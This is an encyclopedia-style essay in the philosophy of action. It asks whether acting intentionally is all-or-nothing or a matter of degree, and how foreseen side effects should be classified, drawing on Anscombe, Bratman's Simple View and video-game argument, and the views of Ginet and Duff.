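# Whether acting intentionally is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, and how tolerated side effects are classified

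## Acts, intentions and the kinds of effect in dispute

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them, and intentional action is one of its central topics. Buying a ticket is clearly intentional and tripping over a rug is clearly not, but much of what people do is harder to classify. Some philosophers hold that whatever a person does is either intentional or unintentional. Others recognise a third class, or think that acting intentionally is a matter of degree. They disagree most sharply over effects that a person foresees and tolerates, and over successes that owe more to luck than to skill. The question also matters outside philosophy, because moral judgement and criminal law usually treat a harm more severely when someone caused it intentionally.

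### Three uses of "intention"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three ways of speaking about intention in *Intention* (1957), the short book from which much of the modern discussion starts. A woman may have an intention for the future, as when she intends to repaint the kitchen in spring but has not yet started. She may act with an intention, as when she moves the sofa with the intention of painting the wall behind it. And she may do something intentionally, as when she moves the sofa on purpose rather than by stumbling against it.

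Anscombe found it implausible that the word "intention" simply has three meanings, as "bank" has two. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, explains that she thought the uses were too closely related for that, and that a theory of intention ought to explain how they are related. One of her examples, quoted in Holton's *Anscombe II*, shows the relation. Someone on the way upstairs who is asked why might reply "I am going to fetch my camera", "I am fetching my camera" or "in order to fetch my camera". The replies belong to different uses, but any of them would answer the question.

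However, they are interchangeable only up to a point. A person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so an intention can exist before any act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports that most work since the American philosopher Donald Davidson's writings of the 1970s has therefore started from intending as a state of mind that commits the agent to doing something, and has tried to explain the other two uses in terms of it. Philosophers closer to Anscombe resist that order of explanation. Both approaches leave open whether a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it, and much of the dispute over side effects is about this question.

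### One act under several descriptions

A single act has many true descriptions. In Anscombe's example, a man who is sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing Smith's plank and making a squeaky noise with the saw. If he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's, he saws the plank intentionally but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank. For this reason philosophers say that an act is intentional "under a description", and the question whether an act was intentional is incomplete unless it specifies a description.

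In 1956 Anscombe opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, whom she considered a murderer for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some defended Truman by saying that he had merely signed a piece of paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, such defences led her to write *Intention*. A person who intentionally does one thing, such as moving a hand, may in doing so intentionally do another, such as directing the deaths of thousands.

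To find which descriptions of an act are intentional, Anscombe proposed asking the agent "Why are you doing that?" The act is intentional under a description if the agent accepts the question when it is asked about the act so described. He rejects it if he answers "I didn't know I was doing that" or "I only noticed that I was". He accepts it if he mentions something he is trying to bring about, interprets the act ("out of curiosity"), or points to some past good or harm that he is repaying. Anscombe thought he accepts it even if he answers "for no particular reason", much as "none" is a good answer to someone who asks how much money is in your pocket.

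Asking "why?" repeatedly reveals an order among the descriptions of an act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* uses Anscombe's example of a man at a pump. He is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is replenishing the house's supply. Each answer redescribes the same act and comes closer to his goal. He may also be throwing a funny shadow on the rock behind him, but that description, though true, is not one of these answers.

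An action can also be described by its effects. In Davidson's standard example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, the man performs one action with three descriptions, and it is intentional only under the first two. If what a person does causes something, then causing it is usually also something the person did, a pattern the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. Philosophers therefore move freely between asking whether someone brought about an effect intentionally and asking whether the act was intentional under a description that mentions the effect.

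### The builder at night

Suppose a builder has to finish a handrail before a morning inspection. At eleven at night one bracket is still missing, and to attach it he must drill into the wall between two flats. He knows that the neighbours are asleep on the other side and that the drill will wake them. He is sorry, but he drills anyway. The drill bit goes through a cable he had no reason to suspect was there. He bolts on the bracket and finishes the handrail.

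In a variant, the bolt will hold only if it goes into a wooden post somewhere behind the plaster. The builder's detector is broken, so he guesses where to drill and happens to hit the post.

| What the builder does | Is it in his plan? | Does he expect it? | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the job | Yes, as the end | Yes | End |
| Makes a hole | Yes, as a step | Yes | Means |
| Wakes the neighbours | No | Yes | Tolerated effect |
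| Cuts the cable | No | No | Accident |
| Variant: strikes the post by a guess | Yes, as a step | No, he only hopes | Accidental success |

The intended effects are the end and the means, since the builder aims at both. Every other effect is a side effect. Some philosophers use the term more narrowly. Knobe, in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, defines a side effect as an outcome that the agent knows the behaviour will bring about but does not act for the sake of. The neighbours' waking fits that definition, but the severed cable does not, because the builder did not know about the cable. A tolerated effect is a side effect that the agent expects, or at least thinks possible, and accepts, whether with regret, as this builder does, or with indifference.

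Nobody seriously disputes that the builder makes the hole intentionally, or that he cuts the cable unintentionally. The dispute is about his waking the neighbours, which he does knowingly but for no purpose. Anscombe discussed a similar case, in which a man at a pump knows that the water will poison the household and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She wrote that this answer falls outside the range by which she had defined intentional action, although she went on to ask whether a man can determine his intentions just by what he says they are. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a similar pumper, who carries on for his pay after learning of the poison, poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm.

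The lucky guess raises a different difficulty, because the builder aims at the result but has no reliable way of getting it. Success can also be accidental when the result comes about in a way the agent never planned. Davidson imagined a man who fires at someone he wants to kill. The bullet goes wide, but the noise frightens some wild pigs, which stampede and trample the victim to death. The man has got what he wanted, but it sounds odd to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

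### Four questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about such cases often go astray because the parties are answering different questions. At least four need separating:

1. Is every act, under a given description, either intentional or unintentional?
2. Does the state of intending have degrees?
3. Does "intentional" name a point on a scale?
4. Does the agent's plan alone settle what he does intentionally, or does his whole conception of the act settle it?

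The phrase "under a given description" matters because the same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The builder's drilling is intentional as the making of a hole and unintentional as the cutting of a cable, but it is a bit of both only because it has more than one description. Philosophers who believe in a third class make the stronger claim that an act can be neither intentional nor unintentional under a single description.

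This would be a contradiction if "unintentional" meant "not intentional". The builder must either wake the neighbours intentionally or not wake them intentionally. But if he does not wake them intentionally, it does not follow that he wakes them unintentionally, just as a person who is not happy need not be unhappy. "Unintentionally" suggests something more definite, such as ignorance, a slip or a mistake, and a man who expected to wake his neighbours made no mistake. A falling leaf is a trivial example of something neither intentional nor unintentional, but the interesting claim is about what people do. According to *Intentional, Unintentional, or Neither?* (2012), those who have accepted such a middle ground include Lowe, Mele, Moser, Sverdlik and Wasserman, and two of the main motives for it are side effects and lucky success. The builder example includes both.

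Whether intending has degrees is a question about a state of mind, so it can arise even when no one acts. Someone may be more or less committed to repainting the kitchen and never buy the paint. The usual model for degrees of intention is belief. A person can be fully convinced that it will rain or give it a one-in-three chance, and some philosophers think intentions can likewise be partial. Their usual examples are people who pursue two goals at once, knowing that only one can succeed.

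The lucky guess shows why this is separate from the idea of a scale for acting intentionally. The builder is fully committed to striking the post, and no one would say that he half intends it. If his striking it is less than fully intentional, the reason must be something else, perhaps how little control he had. The idea of a scale can also be read in two ways. On the first, acts are more or less intentional, as stones are more or less heavy. On the second, whether an act is intentional depends on something that comes in degrees, but there is a cut-off, as there is for passing an exam. A philosopher who prefers the second reading can still say that every act is either intentional or not.

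People call some acts more intentional than others, but that does not settle whether acting intentionally is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Across three experiments with 660 participants, *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* found that people viewed unjustified harms as "more intentional" than justified ones. They may have had a scale in mind. But when an agent had a choice and knowingly did harm for no good reason, participants also concluded that he must really have desired and intended it, so the higher ratings may come at least partly from different assumptions about his desires and intentions.

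The remaining question depends on the difference between a plan and a conception of the act. The plan is the agent's representation of the end and the steps meant to bring it about. The builder's plan contains the bracket, the bolt and the hole. His conception of the act is everything he thinks he is doing, which includes the whole plan and also waking the neighbours. The cable is in neither. One way to tell whether an item belongs to the plan is to imagine it missing. The plan would have failed if the drill had not made a hole, but it would have gone just as well if the neighbours had been away, and the builder would only have been wrong about one thing he thought he was doing. Another sign is whether the agent has to think about how to bring the item about. The builder has to work out which bit will make a hole of the right size, but he gives no thought to how to make sure the neighbours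 wake.

An agent's plan, in this sense, does not depend on what he chooses to tell himself about it. Anscombe thought it absurd that a bomber who killed civilians as his means of forcing a surrender could keep the killing out of his intentions by privately directing his mind to something else. Likewise, the builder cannot exclude the hole from his plan by telling himself that he cares only about the handrail.

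The plan and the rest of the conception are less obviously separate when an agent deliberates carefully, and Rozeboom raises a puzzle about such cases. Suppose that the builder weighs the neighbours' sleep against the inspection and then decides to drill. Under a principle Rozeboom calls "Holistic Decisions", a fully rational agent who takes an important side effect into account in deciding to act also decides to bring about that side effect. If deciding to do something is forming an intention to do it, then the builder intends to wake the neighbours, and a conscientious builder seems to intend more than a thoughtless one would. Each step looks plausible, but most people would rather keep the idea that one can rationally foresee an important effect without intending it, and to keep it they must reject one of the steps.

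### The main views

The principal positions are these:

- On the Simple View, which Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, named and went on to reject, a person does something intentionally only if he intends to do it, so that the builder does not wake the neighbours intentionally.
- On a second view, people bring about intentionally what they knowingly accept as well as what they aim at, so that he does.
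- Believers in a third class say that some acts, perhaps including this one, are neither intentional nor unintentional.
- Defenders of partial intention hold that a person can intend something to a greater or lesser degree.
- Others hold that acting intentionally rests on a graded quality such as control, perhaps with a threshold below which a success like the lucky guess no longer counts.

Since these views answer different questions, a philosopher can hold several of them together. Someone might accept the Simple View, allow that intentions come in degrees, and add that even a full intention does not make an act intentional when its success is mostly luck. The first two views disagree about whether the builder wakes the neighbours intentionally, but even they can be reconciled if intention is defined broadly enough. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a person intends every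 foreseen consequence of a voluntary act. On that definition the builder both intends to wake the neighbours and wakes them intentionally, but we then need another term for the difference between what he was aiming at and what he was putting up with.

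## The view that only planned effects are brought about intentionally

Sidgwick held that a person intends the effects he foresees. The opposing view is that a person intends only his ends and means, and does intentionally only what he intends. On this view, the builder does not wake the neighbours intentionally, however sure he was that he would, because waking them is not part of his plan. In the strictest version, everything an agent does either carries out his plan or is unintentional.

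One attraction of the view is that plans set a standard of success. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, observes that an agent's plan determines whether an action fully succeeds, and that further effects make no difference. The view also explains why we use the same word for a state of mind and a way of acting. Bratman, who rejects the view, grants that it seems commonsensical at first and that moral philosophers often assume it.

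The core of this position is the Simple View, which holds that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. Myles Brand, in a chapter of Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's *Contemporary Action Theory* (1997), specifies that the agent must have the intention immediately before or during the act. This does not require planning in advance, since a person can wave an arm on the spur of the moment. For such cases, John Searle distinguished a prior intention from an "intention in action", which exists only during the act. Bratman, who named the Simple View, counts Searle and Bruce Aune among those who already held an equivalent view. Frederick Adams, J. L. A. Garcia and Hugh McCann have since defended the Simple View, McCann more than once, including in *The Simple View again*.

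The Simple View gives only a necessary condition for acting intentionally, so it is weaker than the strict dichotomy. It leaves open whether the builder wakes his neighbours unintentionally. A strict dichotomist must also claim that everything outside the plan is unintentional, which believers in a third class deny, and that carrying out the plan is enough for acting intentionally. The second claim faces a problem when people plan to do something unintentionally.

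### What goes into a plan

*Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul, 2011) describes the usual causal theory of action, in which an act is intentional only if an intention causes it and the outcome accords with the agent's representation of his aim. Leaving aside cases where the intention causes the outcome by a fluke, whether a side effect is brought about intentionally then depends on how much that representation includes, and theorists of plans disagree about this.

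Bratman places Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) in a tradition that explains intentional action by the agent's desires and beliefs. On such a theory, whether the builder wakes the neighbours intentionally depends on how an act must be related to those desires and beliefs. He believes that he will wake them but has no desire to. If an effect is intentional only when the agent wants it or something it leads to, he does not wake them intentionally. He does if it is enough that he wants the handrail finished and believes that he will wake them in the process.

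Brand holds that a plan is the cognitive content of an intention, and that a person intends only what one of his plans represents. Plans are sketchy. Someone who sets out to post a letter plans a few main steps, such as leaving the house, walking, reaching the postbox and putting the letter in. He has no representation of the twenty-third step, or of going round a pothole he has not yet seen, but he takes that step and avoids that pothole intentionally. Brand therefore rejects the Simple View. He argues that the objection that the walker forms a fresh intention just before each step confuses planning with monitoring, the feedback by which a walker keeps his footing while carrying out a plan he already has.

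The implications of Brand's reasoning for side effects are less clear. The twenty-third step is intentional because it is part of walking, which is in the plan, and waking the neighbours is not part of drilling in that way. But Brand also says that we call acts intentional because we could in principle hold the agent responsible for them, and we could hold the builder responsible for the neighbours' bad night. Taken alone, that reason would make tolerated side effects count as intentional, as footsteps do.

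Pruss states more explicitly that an agent does not accomplish effects beyond his ends and means, even if he foresees them. However, a plan may leave details open. Suppose a chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and means it literally, and the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices. The chief executive planned for some process or other to win the contract, and the bombing was that process, so he accomplished the bombing without intending it. Pruss then proposes that a person brings something about intentionally if he accomplishes it while believing that it might be part of accomplishing his plan. On this proposal, the chief executive brought about the bombing intentionally if he suspected that the subordinate would resort to bombs, but not if he never imagined it.

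This definition conflicts with the Simple View, because the suspicious chief executive does something intentionally that, on Pruss's account, he does not intend. It still excludes tolerated effects, and it easily accounts for the walker's footsteps because they are the details by which his plan comes true.

### Three tests and two bombers

Whether an agent intends an effect should show up in how he thinks and behaves. Bratman describes three roles that an intention normally plays, and each can serve as a test. An intention poses problems for further reasoning, filters out options incompatible with it, and guides the agent's efforts. A runner who intends to be at the track by nine has to work out how to get there, cannot also arrange to be across town at nine, and walks faster if he notices that he is late. He also expects the race to wear down his sneakers, but he doesn't look for a way to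 wear them down, turn down other plans because they would spare the sneakers, or adjust his stride if the soles aren't wearing down.

Bratman notes in a footnote that a runner might watch the wear on his sneakers to judge how far he has run and still not intend to wear them down. Keeping track of an effect therefore doesn't prove that someone intends it, although a complete lack of interest in the effect is evidence that they don't.

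Bratman's best-known use of these ideas is a pair of wartime cases, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, about two bombers who both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children in it and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about this a great deal and concluded that the military gain outweighs the harm.

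Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be in class and which bombs will kill them. If he is also considering a troop movement that would lead the town to evacuate the school, he must give up one plan or the other. If the children are somewhere else that morning, he has a reason to change course. Strategic Bomber doesn't need to make sure that the children die, he can order the troop movement with relief, and if the school is empty he flies on to the plant. By all three tests, Terror Bomber intends the deaths and Strategic Bomber does not.

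Strategic Bomber's worrying need not count against this verdict, because the tests distinguish the two bombers even though both deliberated. *Intended and Foreseen Unavoidable Consequences* (2018) takes up an argument based on this shared deliberation. An intention is typically the conclusion of deliberation, and some philosophers argue that nothing would distinguish the two men if intentions were simply beliefs about what one is going to bring about. The tests also suggest an answer to Rozeboom's puzzle, in which a careful agent seems to decide on every important effect that he weighs. Strategic Bomber weighs the effects to settle whether to bomb the plant. Once he has settled that, he has nothing further to arrange regarding the deaths, so whatever he has "decided" about them does not play the usual role of an intention.

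How finely we should describe a plan is harder to say. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber could say he needs the civilians only to seem dead. Pruss replies that killing them is the means the bomber has chosen to make them seem dead. But that answer doesn't cover Pruss's own example. An always truthful magnate promises to give billions to famine relief if you go into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You know he is human, but this is irrelevant to you, and you shoot.

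Bratman's tests give an awkward result here. You worked out how to kill a mammal, and you would have been just as satisfied with a zebra. Nothing in your reasoning or your aim depended on the victim's being human, so it seems that you intended to kill a mammal but did not intend to kill a human being. The Simple View would then imply that you did not intentionally kill a human being, which is hard to believe. A defender could reply that the plan includes what you know about your target, but then the plan starts to include your whole conception of the act, and it becomes harder to distinguish planned effects from tolerated ones.

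Pruss distinguishes intentional effects from tolerated ones by appealing to the identity of events. The mammal's death is the zookeeper's death, so whoever accomplishes one accomplishes the other, and someone who knows this brings about the zookeeper's death intentionally. The same reasoning does not apply to Strategic Bomber, because the explosion causes the children's deaths and a cause is a different event from its effect. The bomber can therefore accomplish the explosion without accomplishing the deaths. Nor does the reasoning apply to the builder, whose drilling causes the neighbours to wake. This seems to be the best way to count the zookeeper's death as intentional without also counting tolerated effects. However, the classification then depends on which events are identical, and Pruss admits that how to individuate accomplishments still needs working out.

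### The argument from two video games

Bratman accepts that Strategic Bomber does not intend the deaths. He denies that a person who does something intentionally must intend to do it, and his main argument uses a case with no side effects.

The argument depends on a norm of consistency. A person's intentions are "strongly consistent" if he could combine them all into one plan that could succeed while all his beliefs are true. Desires don't have to meet this standard. Someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but it is irrational to intend both. According to Bratman, this is because intentions serve to coordinate what we do over time and with other people, and plans that cannot all be carried out if our beliefs are true don't serve that purpose.

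He builds the case in stages. A skilled player steers a missile towards a target in a difficult video game, doubting that he will succeed. He hits the target in just the way he was trying to, largely through skill, and it seems clear that he hits it intentionally. Next he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. His bad luck with target 2 doesn't make his hitting target 1 any less intentional. Finally, someone links the games so that the player can't hit both targets. If both missiles are about to strike at the same moment, the machines shut down. The player knows this but still tries for both, because he will get a reward for hitting either. Again he hits target 1.

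Trying for both targets is sensible if, for example, he has a 30 per cent chance of hitting each and the attempts are independent. If he tries for one, he wins 30 per cent of the time. If he tries for both, he hits exactly one 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so he does better even if hitting both always shuts the machines down. On these assumptions, two attempts are better than one whenever the chance of hitting each target is below a half.

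The argument then runs:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is exactly the same, so he intends to hit target 2 as well.
4. He knows that he cannot hit both, so these intentions are not strongly consistent.
5. Anyone whose intentions are not strongly consistent is open to a charge of irrationality.
6. The player is open to no such charge.
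7. So he does not have both intentions, and by symmetry he has neither. The Simple View is false.

Bratman suggests that the player may instead intend to try to hit target 1 and to try to hit target 2, and he can carry out both intentions. Hitting target 1 is then only in the "motivational potential" of these intentions, Bratman's term for what a person may do intentionally in carrying out an intention.

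Bratman chose not to use a shorter argument for the same conclusion because it relies on a doubtful premise, held by some philosophers, that to intend to do something one must believe that one will do it. Davidson described a man who presses hard on a typewriter to make ten carbon copies and doubts that it will work. If he succeeds, he makes ten copies intentionally, but if intending required belief, he would not have intended to make them. A defender of the Simple View could reject this requirement, since a cyclist can intend to stop at the bookstore while knowing that he may well forget. Bratman thought the demand for consistency much harder to reject.

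### Replies on behalf of the Simple View

A defender could deny the opening premise and say that the player intentionally hits one of the two targets, but does not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. That might well be the right description if he had one gun and fired it in the general direction of both targets. But in Bratman's case the player guides each hand separately toward its own target, and he stops because he sees that he has hit target 1, so it would be strange to deny that he hit it intentionally.

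McCann rejects step 5. He accepts the demand for consistency but thinks it can be outweighed, as in this case, where it makes sense to have both intentions in the hope of fulfilling one. He points out that Bratman's own statement of the demand includes an "other things equal" clause and allows that violating it can be rational in special circumstances. Bratman answers that the player doesn't need to violate it, because he can pursue the reward just as well by intending to try for each target.

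Whether this answer works depends on what trying involves. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, collects the reasons for thinking that the player does intend to hit each target. One is that trying to do something implies intending to do it, so Bratman's player would have the intentions he was supposed to lack. Another is that having something as a settled goal just is intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from McCann. Bratman admits that the player aims "with the intention" of hitting target 1, but treats the phrase as ambiguous and says that here the player merely "endeavours" to hit it. In McCann's view, this multiplies intention-like states and loses the unity among uses of "intention" that a theory of intention was meant to find.

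Brand opposes the Simple View but agrees with McCann about the argument. He notes that one can derive the inconsistency without mentioning the Simple View, just by saying that the player, as he sits down to play, intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2. If that description is right, the consistency principle is at fault. Brand's example of an exception to the principle involves only one intention. A man finds a log across his driveway and believes he cannot move it, but he has to get his car out. He grabs one end, then the other, and to his surprise succeeds. Brand thinks the man intended to move the log, and not merely to try, even though he believed he couldn't.

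Brand also argues that the assumption that separate intentions should combine into one is too strong in general, since nobody keeps a single plan for everything he means to do, and someone rubbing his stomach one way and his head the other does better to keep the two plans separate. But the player's intentions are simple and similar enough to combine, so Brand does not think this objection rescues the Simple View. He is also unpersuaded by the suggestion that the player intends to hit each target only if he misses the other, because it seems plausible that the player intends unconditionally to hit each one.

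Núñez offers the defender a more precise way out. The usual norm forbids intending two ends that one believes to be incompatible. Núñez's weaker norm forbids intending an end if one believes that intending it would itself prevent another end that one intends. The player believes that hitting target 2 would rule out hitting target 1. But he is far from sure that he will hit whatever he intends to hit, so he need not believe that merely intending to hit target 2 would rule out hitting target 1. He can have both intentions without violating the weaker norm. If target 2 were so easy that intending to hit it was as good as hitting it, the two intentions would be irrational after all, because he would be sabotaging his own pursuit of target 1. This seems the right result in both cases. Núñez does not argue that the weaker norm is the correct one, only that those who think the player may intend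 to hit both targets can still accept it. (Philosophers who believe in partial intentions have another option, which is to say that he intends each to some degree.)

The dispute is ultimately about what intentions are for. If they are mainly for building further plans on, an intention to hit target 1 is of little use to the player, since he can't plan anything on the assumption that he will hit it. But if an intention is a settled pursuit of something, he has two intentions, one for each target. The argument does show that we can't accept both the Simple View and a strict demand for consistency and still regard the player as rational, but McCann's way of resolving the conflict is at least as natural as Bratman's.

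Even if Bratman is right, his argument does little to show that tolerated effects are brought about intentionally, because the player is aiming at target 1 and wants to hit it. Someone who thinks that only planned effects are intentional could concede that the player does not strictly intend to hit target 1, and say that we do intentionally what we aim at. This would still exclude the neighbours' waking. Side effects themselves pose a more direct challenge, since many people are willing to call an effect intentional even though the agent did not aim at it. Nadelhoffer (2006), in *On trying to save the simple view*, cites a growing body of survey evidence that, in cases with a moral element, people are much more likely to judge that an agent brought something about intentionally than that he intended it. This is evidence against the Simple View as an account of the ordinary concept, though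 a philosopher could still defend it as the better way to classify actions.

### Planning to do something unintentionally

The strict dichotomist also holds that carrying out a plan is enough for acting intentionally. Alfred Mele devised a case that puts this in doubt. Someone promises Ann $10,000 for offending Bob unintentionally and nothing for offending him on purpose. Ann knows that when she is absorbed in work she is curt on the telephone without noticing, and that this offends Bob. So she immerses herself in writing a paper. Bob rings, she is curt, and he is offended.

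Gideon Yaffe, who used the case in *Attempts* (2011) to argue that a person can attempt a crime of negligence, says that Ann has offended Bob intentionally, because her intention led to the offence in just the way she expected, without luck or confusion. But if Yaffe is right, Ann can never earn the money, because offending Bob as planned would make the offence intentional. Most people would think that she could earn it.

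Pruss's idea of accomplishment makes the difficulty worse. In another of his examples, a man who plans to feed himself with a bologna sandwich and eats salami by mistake achieves his end, but only by accident, because part of his plan goes unfulfilled. Ann's plan was to offend Bob unintentionally. If she offends him intentionally, part of her plan also goes unfulfilled, so she has not accomplished the offence. But then, by Pruss's definition, she did not bring it about intentionally, which means that it went as planned and she did accomplish it. Each answer leads to its opposite unless Ann fails the definition's other condition, that she believe she is doing something that might belong to her plan. She presumably has no such thought while she is on the telephone.

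Mele's own reply to Yaffe is that by the time Bob rings, Ann has either lost her intention or kept it only in an unconscious form that has no effect on what she does. But people often complete an intentional act after the intention has gone. A prankster who balances a bucket of water over a door and then forgets about it still drenches his victim intentionally, and a poisoner can kill intentionally even if he is asleep when his victims die. Mele answers that these cases differ from Ann's because the prankster did not plan to do anything unintentionally. It is not obvious why that should matter, since agents can be wrong about what they will do intentionally, and including a mistaken belief of that kind in a plan doesn't make it true.

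Another reply is to add the condition that an act consisting in moving one's body is intentional only if one is aware of doing it. The prankster had finished moving by the time the bucket fell, so the condition does not affect him. Ann is still speaking when she gives offence, and she doesn't realise that she is being curt. By starting on the paper, she intentionally brought it about that she would offend Bob, but she does not intentionally offend him when he rings. Similarly, a lecturer who knows that he talks too fast may rely on this habit when he books his next appointment, but he does not talk fast intentionally.

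This condition is too strong, because it would exclude Davidson's typist, who moves his hands and does not know whether he is making ten copies. A weaker condition would fit both cases by requiring only that the agent be aware, while he is moving, that this is what he is trying to do. The typist meets this condition, but Ann does not, because while Bob is on the line she is only trying to get back to her paper. This result is compatible with the Simple View, which does not treat intending as sufficient, but it means that matching an earlier plan cannot be all there is to acting intentionally.

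## The view that knowingly accepted effects are brought about intentionally

If an agent's plan does not determine everything he does intentionally, his beliefs about what he is doing may determine the rest. The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a well-known example in his 1976 article *Practical Reasoning*. A sniper fires at a distant soldier, knowing that the shot will alert the enemy to his presence but thinking that the chance of a kill is worth it. Harman held that the sniper alerts the enemy intentionally, although he does not intend to.

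This verdict rests on the view that people do intentionally whatever falls within their conception of the act, and unintentionally whatever falls outside it. The builder wakes the neighbours intentionally and cuts the cable unintentionally. This is still a dichotomy, but it now separates what the agent knew he was doing from what he did not know. Its defenders can accept everything Bratman's tests show about the two bombers. They will say that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally without intending their deaths.

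Carl Ginet defended an account of this kind in *On Action* (1990). On his account, an agent can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Roughly, it is enough that the agent believes as he acts that he is doing it, and that it comes about in much the way he believes. The second condition excludes flukes. If the builder expects the noise to wake the neighbours, but the vibration sets off their burglar alarm, which wakes them before they hear any drilling, it is less clear that he has woken them intentionally.

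Believing that one will bring about an effect cannot be necessary for bringing it about intentionally, however. Harman's sniper thinks he will probably miss, but if he hits the soldier, he kills him intentionally. Bratman makes a similar point against a view he attributes to Hector-Neri Castañeda, that a person brings something about intentionally if he intends something that he expects to result in it. Bratman's video-game player hits his target intentionally while doubting that anything he intends will result in a hit. A conception of the act must therefore include what the agent is trying to do as well as what he expects to do.

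### The runner's heirloom

Bratman uses his distinction between what people intend and what they do intentionally to account for side effects. In his example, a runner expects a race to wear down his sneakers but does not intend to wear them down. If the runner also notices during the race that the sneakers are wearing down, and they matter to him, perhaps because they are a family heirloom, Bratman thinks we would say that he wears them down intentionally. But these details don't seem to change what he intends. He still isn't looking for a way to wear down his sneakers, and he would presumably be delighted to find them intact at the finish.

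In Bratman's terms, given what the runner believes and cares about, wearing down the sneakers is in the "motivational potential" of his intention to race, as hitting target 1 was for the video-game player. Since Bratman defines that notion by what a person may do intentionally, it cannot explain what makes wearing down the sneakers intentional. Bratman admits this and calls the notion a placeholder. A full theory would replace it with a list of sufficient conditions, and he sketches the one for side effects. A person brings about an effect intentionally if:

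1. he intentionally does something that he intends to do;
2. he believes that doing it will have the effect;
3. it does have the effect; and
4. some further condition holds.

Bratman leaves the further condition open, but he wonders whether it should be that the agent is aware of bringing the effect about and is not indifferent to it. The runner and the builder meet this condition, but Anscombe's man at the pump, who says that he doesn't care about the poison, does not. Because the condition is only part of a sufficient one, he could still be poisoning the household intentionally. But something else would then have to explain why he does so intentionally, and it would be perverse if a man who agonised over the poison acted intentionally and a callous one did not.

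The sketch also covers parts of an act that are too small to appear in a plan. A skilled basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot need not intend to stop on his left foot, even though he knows the shot requires it. If he has recently injured that foot and notices himself landing on it, Bratman would say he stops on it intentionally. Brand's walker similarly takes his twenty-third step intentionally without planning it, although he need not have noticed the step.

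Bratman explains the gap by saying that the two classifications have different uses. We call acts intentional partly to identify those we can hold the agent responsible for, and the runner can't escape responsibility for the heirloom by saying he didn't want to ruin it. We ascribe intentions partly to explain and predict what people will do. If we said that the runner intends to wear down his sneakers merely because he is responsible for their condition, we would ascribe an intention that leads to none of the usual reasoning or effort. Bratman therefore lets responsibility influence what counts as intentional but not what counts as intended.

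### Answering for an effect

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, goes further and makes responsibility part of what "intentionally" means. He distinguishes intended agency from intentional agency. A person intends an effect if he acts in order to bring it about, so that his action has at least partly failed if the effect does not occur. He intentionally brings about both the effects he intends and the expected effects for which he is properly answerable. He is answerable for an effect if he can be called on to explain or justify his act under a description that mentions the effect. Being answerable does not imply being at fault. The builder is answerable for waking the neighbours even if finishing the handrail that night was entirely justified.

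Whether someone is answerable for an effect depends on how it bears on the reasons for acting. An intended effect is part of the agent's reason for acting. An unintended effect may be a reason against acting, as the neighbours' sleep is a reason for a builder not to drill. Or it may be irrelevant, like the marks someone leaves when crossing a snowy lawn that nobody wanted to keep smooth. On Duff's account, the builder wakes the neighbours intentionally, but the walker does not mark the snow intentionally.

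Duff also suggests a way to include a tolerated effect in a description of what the agent intends. Roderick Chisholm illustrated his "principle of the diffusiveness of intention" with a man who shoots at a stag knowing that he will also kill the king. According to Chisholm, the man does not intend the king's death taken alone, but he does intend the combined outcome that the stag and the king both die. Duff objects that the word "and" wrongly implies that the man shoots in order to kill both. He suggests saying instead that the man intends to kill the stag despite the fact that this will kill the king. The builder likewise intends to drill despite the fact that this will wake the neighbours, and the word "despite" marks the effect as a reason against drilling.

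People can therefore agree about everything in an agent's mind and still disagree about what the agent did intentionally. Suppose an examiner fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career. According to Duff, whether she intentionally ruins the career depends on what examiners ought to consider. Someone who thinks the student's prospects were a reason against failing the thesis, even if not a sufficient one, will say that she does. Someone who thinks examiners should consider only academic merit will say that she does not. They need not disagree about whether she intends to ruin the career, since that depends on her own reasons.

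Duff differs even more from Ginet on good side effects. An employer opens a factory in an area of high unemployment because labour is cheap there, and knows that this will benefit the unemployed. Duff denies that he benefits them intentionally, because he is not responsible for their good fortune in a way that would deserve praise. But the employer expects this effect just as confidently as the builder expects to wake the neighbours. If Duff is right, whether an effect is brought about intentionally depends on its value as well as on the agent's conception of the act. Knobe similarly concludes that people's willingness to call a side effect intentional can depend on their attitude to it.

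### Arguments that the builder wakes the neighbours unintentionally

Defenders of the plan-based view offer several arguments against this position, although most are weaker than they seem. The most obvious is that the builder did not want to wake the neighbours and had no reason to. The lack of desire is not decisive, because people often intentionally do things they don't want to do, as when a driver pays a parking fine. But the driver at least has a reason to pay, whereas the builder has no reason to wake anyone.

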